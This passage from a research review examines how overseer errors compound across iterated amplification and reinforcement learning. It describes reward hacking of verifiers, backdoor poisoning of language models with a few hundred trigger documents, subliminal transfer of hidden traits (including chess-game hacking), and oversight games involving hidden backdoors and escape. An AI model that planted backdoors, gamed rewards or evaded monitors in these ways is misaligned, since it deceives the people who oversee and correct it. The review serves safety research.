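The theory doesn't explain every result. Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers with random numbers, which a model would almost never match. J should therefore have been about zero and accuracy should not have changed, but it fell well below the starting model's. Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite another exception in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on the mathematics test, compared with 76% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, even though J is 0.4 at that level and the noise should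 only have slowed learning.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's frequency matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce it. In one study they cite, a language-model judge tended to approve typical opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another, some wrong programs passed incomplete unit tests, but such programs didn't become more common over 800 training steps, and accuracy on new problems didn't fall. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests.

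An overseer may also become easier to fool as the student improves. Gupta and Joshi report that, in a test without reinforcement learning, a verifier with no reference answers went from catching 68% of wrong answers to catching 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

### Correcting the reward

Developers who know the verifier's error rates can adjust the rewards, much as loss correction adjusts labels. Gupta and Joshi describe two methods that Cai and colleagues proposed in 2025. One of them, the backward correction, needs both error rates. It subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This makes the average reward 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. GRPO's scaling would cancel the adjustment, so developers have to apply it after the scaling.

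The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second verifier. In a test where the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Both methods assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is good or bad. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates, and it still made no consistent difference on the model's own mistakes or on BIRD. Nobody has tested either method on errors that a model can learn to trigger, but the proof example suggests that the backward correction would still favor answers that trigger them. Even with the correct average rates, it gives sound proofs an average reward of 1 and faulty divisions about 1.23.

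Mixing in a correct verifier works better. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, the models rewarded for "Certainly" or for near misses recovered most of their lost accuracy. Preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the rewarded trick and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Retraining the reward model every round

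An overseer can't judge the millions of answers that reinforcement learning may require, so developers often train a reward model to predict her judgements, which adds a second source of error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes overoptimisation, the usual pattern when the reward model stays fixed. The model's scores keep rising, while the quality of the answers improves for a time and then often declines.

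Collecting new judgements on the model's latest answers and retraining the reward model on them should help, because the new judgements expose answers that the old reward model overrated. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human and defined which answers were truly better. In each round, it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained a much smaller reward model on those comparisons, then trained a small language model to maximise that reward model's scores.

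In the first round, the true score dropped below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive at similar distances, and the gap between the two reward models' scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample.

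The language model's starting point in each round made a large difference.

| Starting point for each round | Result |
|---|---|
| The original model | Most robust, with the best true scores |
| Partway between the last round's starting and final models | Improved steadily, but couldn't rescue badly overoptimised runs |
| The last round's final model | Overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth |

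A model that has learned to exploit one reward model continues this behavior in the next round. It also gives less varied answers, so it has fewer alternatives to learn from. Restarting the model removes the behavior along with whatever else it learned. That loss matters for iterated amplification, though developers could recover some of what was lost by training the restarted model on labels saved from earlier rounds.

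The large reward model in this experiment was right by definition, so retraining could only bring the small one closer to the truth. With a fallible overseer, retraining brings the reward model closer to her judgements, including the wrong ones. If she approves 95% of proofs with a faulty division, each new reward model will predict her approval of them more accurately.

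## What if the mistakes are chosen to do harm?

The mistakes in the examples so far were accidental. The overseer misses faulty divisions because they are hard to spot, and nobody gains when a student learns to accept them. But someone who slips wrong answers into the training data can choose the ones that do the most damage, and a model with a hidden aim could do the same. Suppose one round's model tends to protect a particular security hole. As a helper, it labels programs with that hole safe and answers every other subquestion correctly, and its successor then trains on those answers.

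*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that most proposals for aligning AI use helper models to train or check a main model, and argues that these proposals fail if the main model can exploit its helpers. It rates the main model's ability to exploit them as high in imitation-based iterated amplification.

### Two rules that produce the same data

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analysed the worst case. Under malicious noise, an adversary replaces each training example with probability β, choosing any question and any label. The adversary knows the correct rule, the mix of questions and the current state of the learner, and has unlimited computing power.

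Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below e if β reaches

e / (1 + e)

The limit holds for any amount of data or computation, and for almost any class of rules worth learning. For an error rate of 5%, it is 0.05/1.05, or one example in 21.

The proof uses two rules that the adversary can make indistinguishable. Suppose two rules for judging proof steps differ only on two unusual kinds of step, U and W. Rule 1 accepts U and rejects W, while rule 2 does the opposite. The kind that the correct rule accepts makes up 5% of the valid steps, and the kind it rejects makes up 5% of the invalid ones. The learner asks for 2,100 valid steps, and the adversary replaces 100 of them.

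| Steps presented as valid | If rule 1 is correct | If rule 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,900 genuine | 1,900 genuine |
| Kind U | 100 genuine | 100 planted |
| Kind W | 100 planted | 100 genuine |

The adversary does the same with the invalid steps. The learner therefore gets identical data in both cases and must give the same answers. If it accepts U and rejects W, it is right under rule 1, but under rule 2 it gets 5% of the valid steps and 5% of the invalid ones wrong. Every other choice also fails under at least one rule. More data would not help because the proportions would stay the same, and an adversary who controls more than one example in 21 could leave the extra examples unchanged.

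A student with enough data can get close to zero errors when the noise is random and its rate is below 50%. If an adversary instead controls a fraction β of the training examples, the best error rate anyone can guarantee is β/(1 − β), which is slightly more than β when β is small. Developers therefore can't count on distillation to reduce errors that an adversary has placed.

Learning is still possible if the corrupted share, β, is small. Kearns and Li showed that a rule that nearly minimises disagreements with a large enough sample has an error rate below e whenever β is below e/4. If an adversary corrupts 1% of the examples, the error rate is therefore at most about 4%. But if the adversary could use all those errors to corrupt the next round, this bound would rise to about 16% after two rounds and 64% after three, even without any amplification.

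Finding such a rule can take too long, although Kearns and Li gave efficient algorithms for some simple classes. A learner also needs more data as β approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that it needs at least on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the distance between β and the limit and d measures how flexible the class of rules is. Dividing Δ by ten multiplies the first term by 100.

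A learner can tolerate a much smaller share of malicious examples if it sees only one kind of example, such as answers the overseer approved. For rules that require some combination of n yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li proved that the tolerable share is below e/(n − 1), where e is the target error rate. With 21 features and a target error rate of 5%, an adversary who controls 0.25% of the examples can keep the learner from reaching the target.

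### Unchanged error rates, concentrated damage

An adversary can also defeat averaging, voting and loss correction without changing the overseer's measured error rates. Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 programs, half of them safe. She misjudges 10% of the safe programs and 10% of the unsafe ones. Of the 5,000 unsafe programs, 400 contain the security hole that the adversary wants to protect.

| | Random mistakes | Placed mistakes |
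|---|---|---|
| Programs with the hole recorded as safe | 40 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| Other unsafe programs recorded as safe | 460 of 4,600 | 140 of 4,600 |
| All unsafe programs recorded as safe | 10% | 10% |
| Safe programs recorded as unsafe | 10% | 10% |
| Student's error rate on programs with the hole | 0% | 100% |
| Student's overall error rate | 0% | 4% |

The last two rows assume a student that can recognise the hole, has plenty of data and always gives the more likely verdict. Averaging now hurts the developers, because 90% of the labels on similar programs are wrong. This error rate also violates the assumption of bounded noise. Voting doesn't help, since every copy of the student accepts the hole.

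The transition matrix is the same in both columns, so developers would apply the same loss correction. For programs with the hole, the corrected probability of being safe is (0.9 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.1), or 100%. The adversary left 40 of the 400 labels correct so that 10% of these programs would be rejected, the same share the overseer rejects of programs that really are safe. Developers therefore can't tell the two groups apart from the labels.

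Robust learning methods can limit the total number of such errors, but not where they fall. A student guaranteed to be 99% accurate may still accept every program with the hole if such programs make up less than 1% of the data. The guarantee also holds only if the questions the student gets in use resemble those in training, and an attacker who knows about the hole can submit only programs that contain it.

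### A few hundred documents

Language models can learn this kind of targeted failure, called a backdoor, from a tiny share of their training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

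For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. This doesn't contradict Kearns and Li's theorem, which concerns average error. The trigger almost never appears in ordinary text, so a model can fail every time the trigger appears and still have a very low average error.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A noise rate that falls as the dataset grows is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe from this kind of attack.

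Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made models switch from English to German, but Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors survive the full training that developers give a model before release. Iterated amplification adds a difficulty, because the model with the backdoor helps to label the next round's data. If any questions in that data contain the trigger, the next model can learn the backdoor again from those labels.

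### When clean data makes the poison stronger

More clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its replies contained only numbers. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then trained a new student on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This student answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

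They found the same effect in several other settings.

| What the student learned to do | Trigger | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Write as if in the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Give misaligned answers | An instruction to care only about passing the grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Read other handwritten digits as 7 | A white patch in the corner | 9.8% | 60.5% |

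Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the name and the task always occur together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly associates German with number lists, which don't come up in conversation. The clean examples contain number lists without German, which leaves the name as the better clue. In their simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears when a question contains the trigger is

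L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean lists are added.

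Unrelated clean data didn't have this effect in the German experiment. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the student never answered in German. Removing the names from the prompts also eliminated the effect. The language-model experiments used two small models and mostly a lightweight form of fine-tuning. One of them learned to answer in German without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

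These results matter for iterated amplification because its labels come from several sources, including the overseer, the model that imitates her and the copies of X. Developers might train a model on one source's labels alone, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor when they combine those labels with the others. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify each example's source, but they haven't tested this. Reading the data isn't a reliable safeguard. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a student misaligned.

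### Traits that pass through unrelated answers

The number lists in the German experiment contained no German and no wrong answers, so by the usual definition their noise rate was zero. Yet they passed a trait from one model to another. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference didn't pass between models with different origins, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

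Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why a common origin helps. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, then under suitable conditions a training step towards any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved. The student can therefore pick up other things the teacher learned, even if the outputs have nothing to do with them.

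Dubiński and colleagues found that students can pick up more harmful traits this way. They trained a teacher to answer in French when a question contained a woman's name, then trained students on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of questions with women's names and on none of the others. In a second experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

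In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than its written answers. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the written numbers for the French backdoor, they needed 50 times as many sequences, and the rate peaked at 17%.

A different starting point for the student reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed animal preferences between small models through number sequences. They counted a student as affected if it preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

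| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise in preference among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing weights mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, where a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Iterated amplification would normally train each model from its predecessor or from the same original model. These conditions favour transfer most when students learn from written answers.

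Replacing labels with rewards doesn't fully prevent this kind of transfer. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write invented words or numbers while a judge with a favourite animal scored their output. The students never saw anything the judge wrote, but their preferences moved detectably towards the judge's in 17 of the 46 valid experiments. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student, so an overseer who uses a model to score answers has some reason to choose an unrelated one.

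*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the signal to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly stopped the transfer. But finding them requires comparing teachers with different traits, and developers may not know which hidden trait to look for.

### Security amplification

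Christiano proposed security amplification in 2016 as a defence against inputs that reliably make an agent behave badly. He measured security by how hard such inputs are to find, not by how common they are. If every round made the search several times harder, attacks could become impractical after enough rounds, even if some harmful inputs still existed.

His method, meta-execution, prevents any one agent from seeing the whole input. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. One copy of the agent sees a sentence only as a list of words, and a different copy holds each word and answers questions about it. Together they work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the phrase. The agents also choose their own wording partly at random, so that an attacker can't easily steer them into producing the phrase. Voting can then correct for occasional accidental failures.

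Splitting the input among copies protects better against trigger phrases than against single trigger words. If the trigger is the name "Michael", some copy still has to read it, though the damage may be limited because that copy contributes only a small part of the answer.

Misleading arguments are harder to split. Christiano suggests that agents check abstract questions, such as whether one statement follows from two others, without reading the whole argument. He admits that an attacker might find an argument that convinces the agents and keeps convincing them at every level of review. No number of rounds would make that attack harder. Christiano isn't sure this would count as a flaw, since the agents would accept the argument for reasons they endorse on reflection. But that reply is weak if the agents share a false belief. For example, an overseer who thinks faulty divisions are valid will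 endorse them at every level.

Some of the overseer's judgements may also be too small to break down further, and an attacker can build an argument around one she gets wrong. Christiano proposes varying the surrounding argument so that less depends on any single intuition.

Langlois's objection, described earlier, was that a harmful input might still control the whole system. William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, added that limiting how much each agent sees also makes it harder for the system to notice an attack. The division that protects individual agents could therefore make the whole system less secure. Christiano later wrote that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Years later, a reader on an AI safety forum asked why hardly anyone discussed security amplification any more. One reply compared security amplification to building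 a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, which wouldn't necessarily behave well itself.

Even if security amplification worked, it would remove only the weaknesses that a model inherits from its human overseer. Christiano says that weaknesses introduced by the learning process would remain and need a separate solution. Backdoors from poisoned data and traits passed on through unrelated answers are both introduced by the learning process.

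## What have experiments with several rounds of language-model supervision found?

The most direct way to see how overseer errors change would be to repeat the 2018 amplification experiment with an overseer that sometimes fails. Richard Möhn began to do this in 2019 with funding from Christiano. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to adapt the 2018 code to reinforcement learning, introduce overseer failures and measure how they affected the overall failure rate. He wanted to know when amplification makes failures more common, and whether it always needs an explicit safeguard such as Christiano's voting scheme.

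Möhn's first experiments used a very small model and easy tasks to find problems in the code quickly. Encouragingly, X became more reliable than Amplify^H'(X), the system that produced its training answers. In the 2018 experiment, where H never failed, X was always the less accurate of the two. The difference could arise if X averages out occasional failures in its training answers. Möhn learned little from the other results, which either confirmed that the code worked as he expected or were spoiled by his own mistakes.

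The project stopped soon afterwards. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020), Möhn explained that his funding had ended in January and that two other funds had rejected his applications. Nobody appears to have completed the test since. The closest experiments pass labels along a chain of models, let an overseer repair a training set, or train models on their own outputs. All of them leave out the amplification step, in which a wrong answer can spoil a larger answer built from it.

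### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as a stand-in for a fallible human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

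(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses this measure.

Students beat their teachers in almost every test, but by very different amounts. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. In chess, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was only slightly smaller, but almost nothing from the smallest teachers. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%, which is discouraging for training reward models this way. Somerstep and colleagues later found that GPT-3.5-Turbo gained no mathematical reasoning ability from its weaker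 teachers.

The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions, a perfect student would agree with it on 70% of them. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers noticeably more often than the teachers were right. The copying began before the students had seen every training example once. Stopping training at the best moment greatly improved accuracy, but finding that moment required correct labels.

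To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confident answers, even when they differ from the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On some tasks it helped little or made results worse, including tasks where larger models do worse even with correct labels. Because the term rewards confidence whether or not an answer is correct, it also preserves the student's own errors.

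These results may overstate how well the method works. Pretraining had probably exposed the students to questions much like the test questions, so the weak labels only had to elicit abilities the students already had. Burns and colleagues checked this with an image model that had never trained on labelled images. When trained on a weaker teacher's labels, it still recovered 40% to 60% of the gap. They also expect future models to be much better at predicting what a human would say, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's mistakes.

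### Does a chain of students do better?

Burns and colleagues tested a chain of supervision on chess puzzles. The weakest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught the next, with two intermediate models between the first teacher and the final student. The chain recovered more of the gap between the weakest model's accuracy and that of a student trained on correct labels than direct training by the weakest model did, especially for the largest students. Accuracy also kept rising as students grew, whereas it levelled off with direct training.

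In early experiments, the chain helped only slightly on the language tasks and made no difference in predicting people's preferences. Burns and colleagues suspect that chains help when a student learns much better from a teacher close to its own size, which was true in chess but not in the other two settings.

A calculation illustrates their explanation. Suppose the first teacher is right 40% of the time, and three successively larger students could reach 50%, 60% and 70% with correct labels. In a chain, each student recovers a fixed share of the gap between its immediate teacher's accuracy and the accuracy it could reach with correct labels.

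| Pattern | Recovered directly | Recovered at each link | Final accuracy, direct | Final accuracy, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps much easier, as in chess | 10% | 40% | 43% | 58% |
| Large gaps easier, as in the language tasks | 50% | 30% | 55% | 55% |

The calculation assumes that a student corrects inherited mistakes as readily as new ones. This assumption may be wrong, because a mistake that one student failed to correct is probably hard for other students to correct too.

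In the chess experiment with trust functions described earlier, intermediate models helped only slightly unless a trust function also removed doubtful labels at each step. Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that methods that change the training procedure, including chains of intermediate models, often need several teachers, repeated queries or complicated pipelines.

Errors shrank along the chess chains, but every student was larger than its teacher. In iterated amplification, the overseer is supposed to produce the improvement by combining several answers, and the next student may be no larger than the last. The chess chains also had no overseer after the first round, and the questions did not get harder. They show that a more capable student can undo some inherited mistakes. A student the same size as its teacher would have less unused knowledge to draw on.

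### Letting the overseer repair the labels

An overseer who stays involved can compare the student's answers with the labels it learned from and keep the better ones. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested a procedure of this kind. They start with a training set of questions and unreliable answers, and each round has five steps:

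1. The developers divide the training set into halves and train one model on each half.
2. Each model answers the questions in the half it did not train on.
3. The overseer compares each new answer with the recorded one.
4. New answers that win replace the old ones, up to a limit of 15% of the training set. If more than that win, the overseer's most confident choices take priority.
5. A fresh copy of the original pretrained model trains on the updated set.

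Dividing the data prevents a model from repeating a wrong answer it memorised. The 15% limit controls how fast the training set changes.

Ye and colleagues compared this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on comparisons. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. It keeps the original labels and continues training the same model each round.

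Small language models supplied the first answers and the comparisons, and larger models were the students. Over several rounds on school mathematics, database queries and instruction-following, label refinement improved the students in all four combinations of task and model size. DPO improved them little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. The database results may be less reliable because they come from BIRD, the dataset in which Zhu and Kang corrected 62% of the examples they checked.

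DPO worked when the comparisons always favoured the better answer. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model let the student learn the judge's mistakes. A strong penalty prevented that but kept the student too close to a starting model that had already learned wrong answers. Label refinement avoids this trade-off because each new student starts afresh, so it can differ a lot from the previous student without building on that student's errors.

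### When does refinement help?

Refinement can also introduce mistakes, because the overseer sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Let e be the share of recorded answers that are wrong, w the share of new answers that are wrong, and c the chance that the overseer picks the right answer when only one of the two is right. If the two kinds of mistake are independent and there is no limit on replacements, the share of wrong answers after a round is

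e − e × (1 − w) × c + (1 − e) × w × (1 − c)

The second term is the share of answers that change from wrong to right, and the third is the share that change from right to wrong. With e at 40%, w at 30% and c at 70%, the share of wrong answers falls to about 26%. If the new and old answers are equally accurate, the data improve whenever c is above one half, which is the condition Ye and colleagues give.

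This condition becomes stricter if the training set becomes more accurate than the students. If 10% of the recorded answers and 20% of the students' new answers are wrong, the overseer has to choose correctly more than 69% of the time.

The condition must also hold for each kind of question. The overseer who accepts 70% of faulty divisions would choose the right verdict on them only 30% of the time. Her student accepts all of them, so w is 100%. One unlimited round of refinement would raise the share of faulty divisions with a wrong label from 70% to 91%, even while the rest of the training set improved.

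The comparisons were still necessary. When Ye and colleagues skipped them and replaced a fixed share of labels with the students' answers, performance declined over the rounds, even though the students were at first more accurate than the labels they learned from. Ye and colleagues suggest that the decline may be a case of model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on generated data lose quality and variety. Comparisons by even an unreliable judge added enough information to prevent the decline.

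### Two rounds with people

Ye and colleagues then replaced the small models with people, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers to everyday instructions. One worker, asked to explain the term "random forest", described a natural forest that nobody had mapped. The student's answer correctly described a machine-learning method that combines decision trees, and another worker chose it to replace the first worker's answer.

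For each method, workers made 1,000 comparisons per round and had 30 to 60 seconds for each. Label refinement improved the student, a 70-billion-parameter model, quickly in both rounds. With DPO, the student improved slowly when the penalty was strong, and quickly before levelling off when it was weak. The pattern resembled the earlier tests in which the first answers were unreliable but the comparisons were good. These answers were apparently fairly easy to judge even in a hurry, so the study is weaker evidence about tasks that people can't judge well.

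In over 20% of comparisons in each round, workers were at least moderately confident that the student's answer was better than the human one. They chose the student's answer less often in the second round. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers may have become too complex to judge quickly, or that the students may not have been good enough to keep improving on the labels. Two rounds are too few to tell which explanation is right, or whether progress would soon have stopped.

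Overall, errors shrank in these experiments. But the questions stayed the same and the overseer never relied on the student's help, so the student's mistakes could not impair her judgement. The small model that made the comparisons had also trained on correct answers, which an overseer of very hard tasks would lack.

### Models trained on their own outputs

If nobody corrects the labels, a bad tendency might grow as each model learns from the last. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (an operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further). They trained a first model on examples of one trait, then trained each later model on answers or documents written by its predecessor. The seven traits tested were mystical bliss, misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, contempt for humanity and pessimism about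 NVIDIA shares.

Another language model scored how strongly each trait appeared, on a scale up to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with that trait.

| Training in each cycle | Starting point | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the last model's answers | Initial model | Trait persisted or faded |
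| Imitating the last model's documents | Initial model | Trait persisted or faded; it grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Preferring the last model's answers | Initial model | Mostly no growth |
| Preferring the last model's answers | Last model | Trait grew across many settings |

With enough examples, the mystical trait persisted for at least 20 cycles of imitation without growing. Each cycle started from the initial model, so the trait could carry over only through the training examples. Restarting from the initial model therefore doesn't remove a mistake already in the labels. The error gain per cycle was about 1 with plenty of data and often below 1 with little data.

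Traits rarely grew under imitation, and small changes to the setup often stopped the growth. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples and each later one from 30 or 40. With 26 initial examples, it nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues repeated one of the runs in which it had grown ten times from the same first model, changing only the random choices in later cycles, and it did not grow in any of them. In a similar test, sycophancy grew again in five of ten runs, but in none when they also retrained the first model. Growth was somewhat easier to reproduce when models learned from documents.

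When traits did grow under imitation, the models usually became less coherent. In one run, the superstitious model eventually wrote almost nothing but strings of lucky emojis. An overseer would notice such output, so this kind of growth is less dangerous than a subtle change in otherwise sensible answers.

Such a change did occur when preference training continued from one model to the next. Each cycle used DPO to make the latest model's answers more likely and the initial model's answers less likely. This simulates users who consistently prefer the newest version. Several traits grew steadily, in some runs to an extreme. The answers often remained coherent, but their sentences became shorter.

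The starting model matters because a trait's growth can compound across cycles. Suppose each cycle triples the odds of a trait compared with the model it starts from, and the trait first appears in 1% of answers. If every cycle restarts from the initial model, the trait stays at about 3%. If each cycle continues from the last model, the trait reaches 8% after two cycles, 21% after three and 71% after five. Real training is less regular, but restarting from the initial model did eliminate most of the growth. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and in that case the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

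Wolf and colleagues likewise got the best results by restarting the language model whenever they retrained its reward model. All three sets of experiments support carrying the data forward between rounds and discarding the weights. This protects against training that repeatedly pushes one model in the same direction, but it helps much less with an overseer's consistent mistakes, because those are carried forward in the data.

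Roe and colleagues' experiments had no overseer who could notice a trait or accidentally reward it, and nobody combined answers. They measured personality and belief, with 12 questions per trait, but not accuracy. A tendency to accept faulty divisions could behave differently, especially if it helps a model produce answers that its overseer likes. The training sets were small, and the models came from only two families.

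Some earlier experiments found more growth than Roe and colleagues did. They cite work by Wang and colleagues in which a political bias grew when GPT-2 trained repeatedly on its own articles, and work by Xu and colleagues in which models came to favour their own writing more strongly. They also cite studies in which training a model on its own outputs improved the quality of those outputs. The direction of change therefore seems to depend on the trait and the training method. Persistence was the most common result in Roe and colleagues' tests, but it is not universal.

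### A chain of overseers

In each round, a model may also try to deceive its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed despite this. In their scheme, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the chain's success rate is the product of the rates at each step.

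Engels and colleagues estimated these rates from games between language models. In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers and a third judged which was right. In other games, models tried to hide a backdoor in a program, avoid detection in the party game Mafia, or escape from a fictional AI company. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each side of each game. The overseer's chance of winning is

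1 / (1 + 10^((rating of the overseen model − rating of the overseer)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, while a lead of 400 points gives the stronger side 91%.

More steps create more chances to fail, but they also narrow the ability gap at each step. Which effect matters more depends on how much the game favours the overseer. The table applies the formula to a total gap of 400 points in general ability, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating on either side of the game.

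| Overseer's lead over an equally able opponent | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

A chain of overseers therefore helps only if the game already favours the overseer. The gain in this example is modest, but Engels and colleagues found much larger gains in some other cases, particularly when the total gap was wide.

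Debate gave the best result in their experiments. On a test of common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost no advantage. On another dataset, greater ability helped neither side much. Even with the best number of steps, debate's estimated success rate was only 51.7% for a final model 400 points above the first overseer. A judge who picked a side at random in a single debate would succeed 50% of the time. The estimates for the other games were between 9.4% and 13.5%. Success generally became less likely as the gap between the final model and the first overseer widened.

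Failures accumulate in this model by design, because one failed step makes the whole chain fail and no later overseer can repair it. The model also leaves out amplification and training. An AI system that loses the game to its overseer is assumed to become trustworthy, but the model doesn't represent how losing would change the system's behaviour.

The low success rates are best read as estimates for these particular games. The researchers prompted models to act deceptively, played out only single steps, and multiplied the results, which assumes that each new overseer's chance of success doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or fade. For example, if one overseer teaches its successor to overlook a particular backdoor, the successor's chance of missing it could be close to 100%, however capable the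 successor is in general.

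## How much outside checking keeps errors from accumulating?

When a model learns only from its predecessor's answers, its training data can't reveal that both models have drifted from the truth. Correct information from outside the loop can limit the drift. It might come from saved human data, a checker who rejects bad answers, or an expert who audits a sample.

Most research on this question concerns model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on generated data. Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to it with experiments in which each model's outputs replaced its training data for the next model. They found that rare events disappeared from the outputs and the models' behaviour narrowed, according to the survey *Context Collapse* (2026).

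### Replacing old data or keeping it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers keep the old data and add the new. Their simplest case is a linear model with d features that learns from T questions, whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². The first model's expected squared error is

V = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

That model then labels the same questions for its successor, with fresh noise of the same size. If developers discard the old labels, the second model's weights are the first model's weights plus an error from the fresh noise. The errors are independent, so their variances add. After n rounds the expected squared error is n × V, as Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved.

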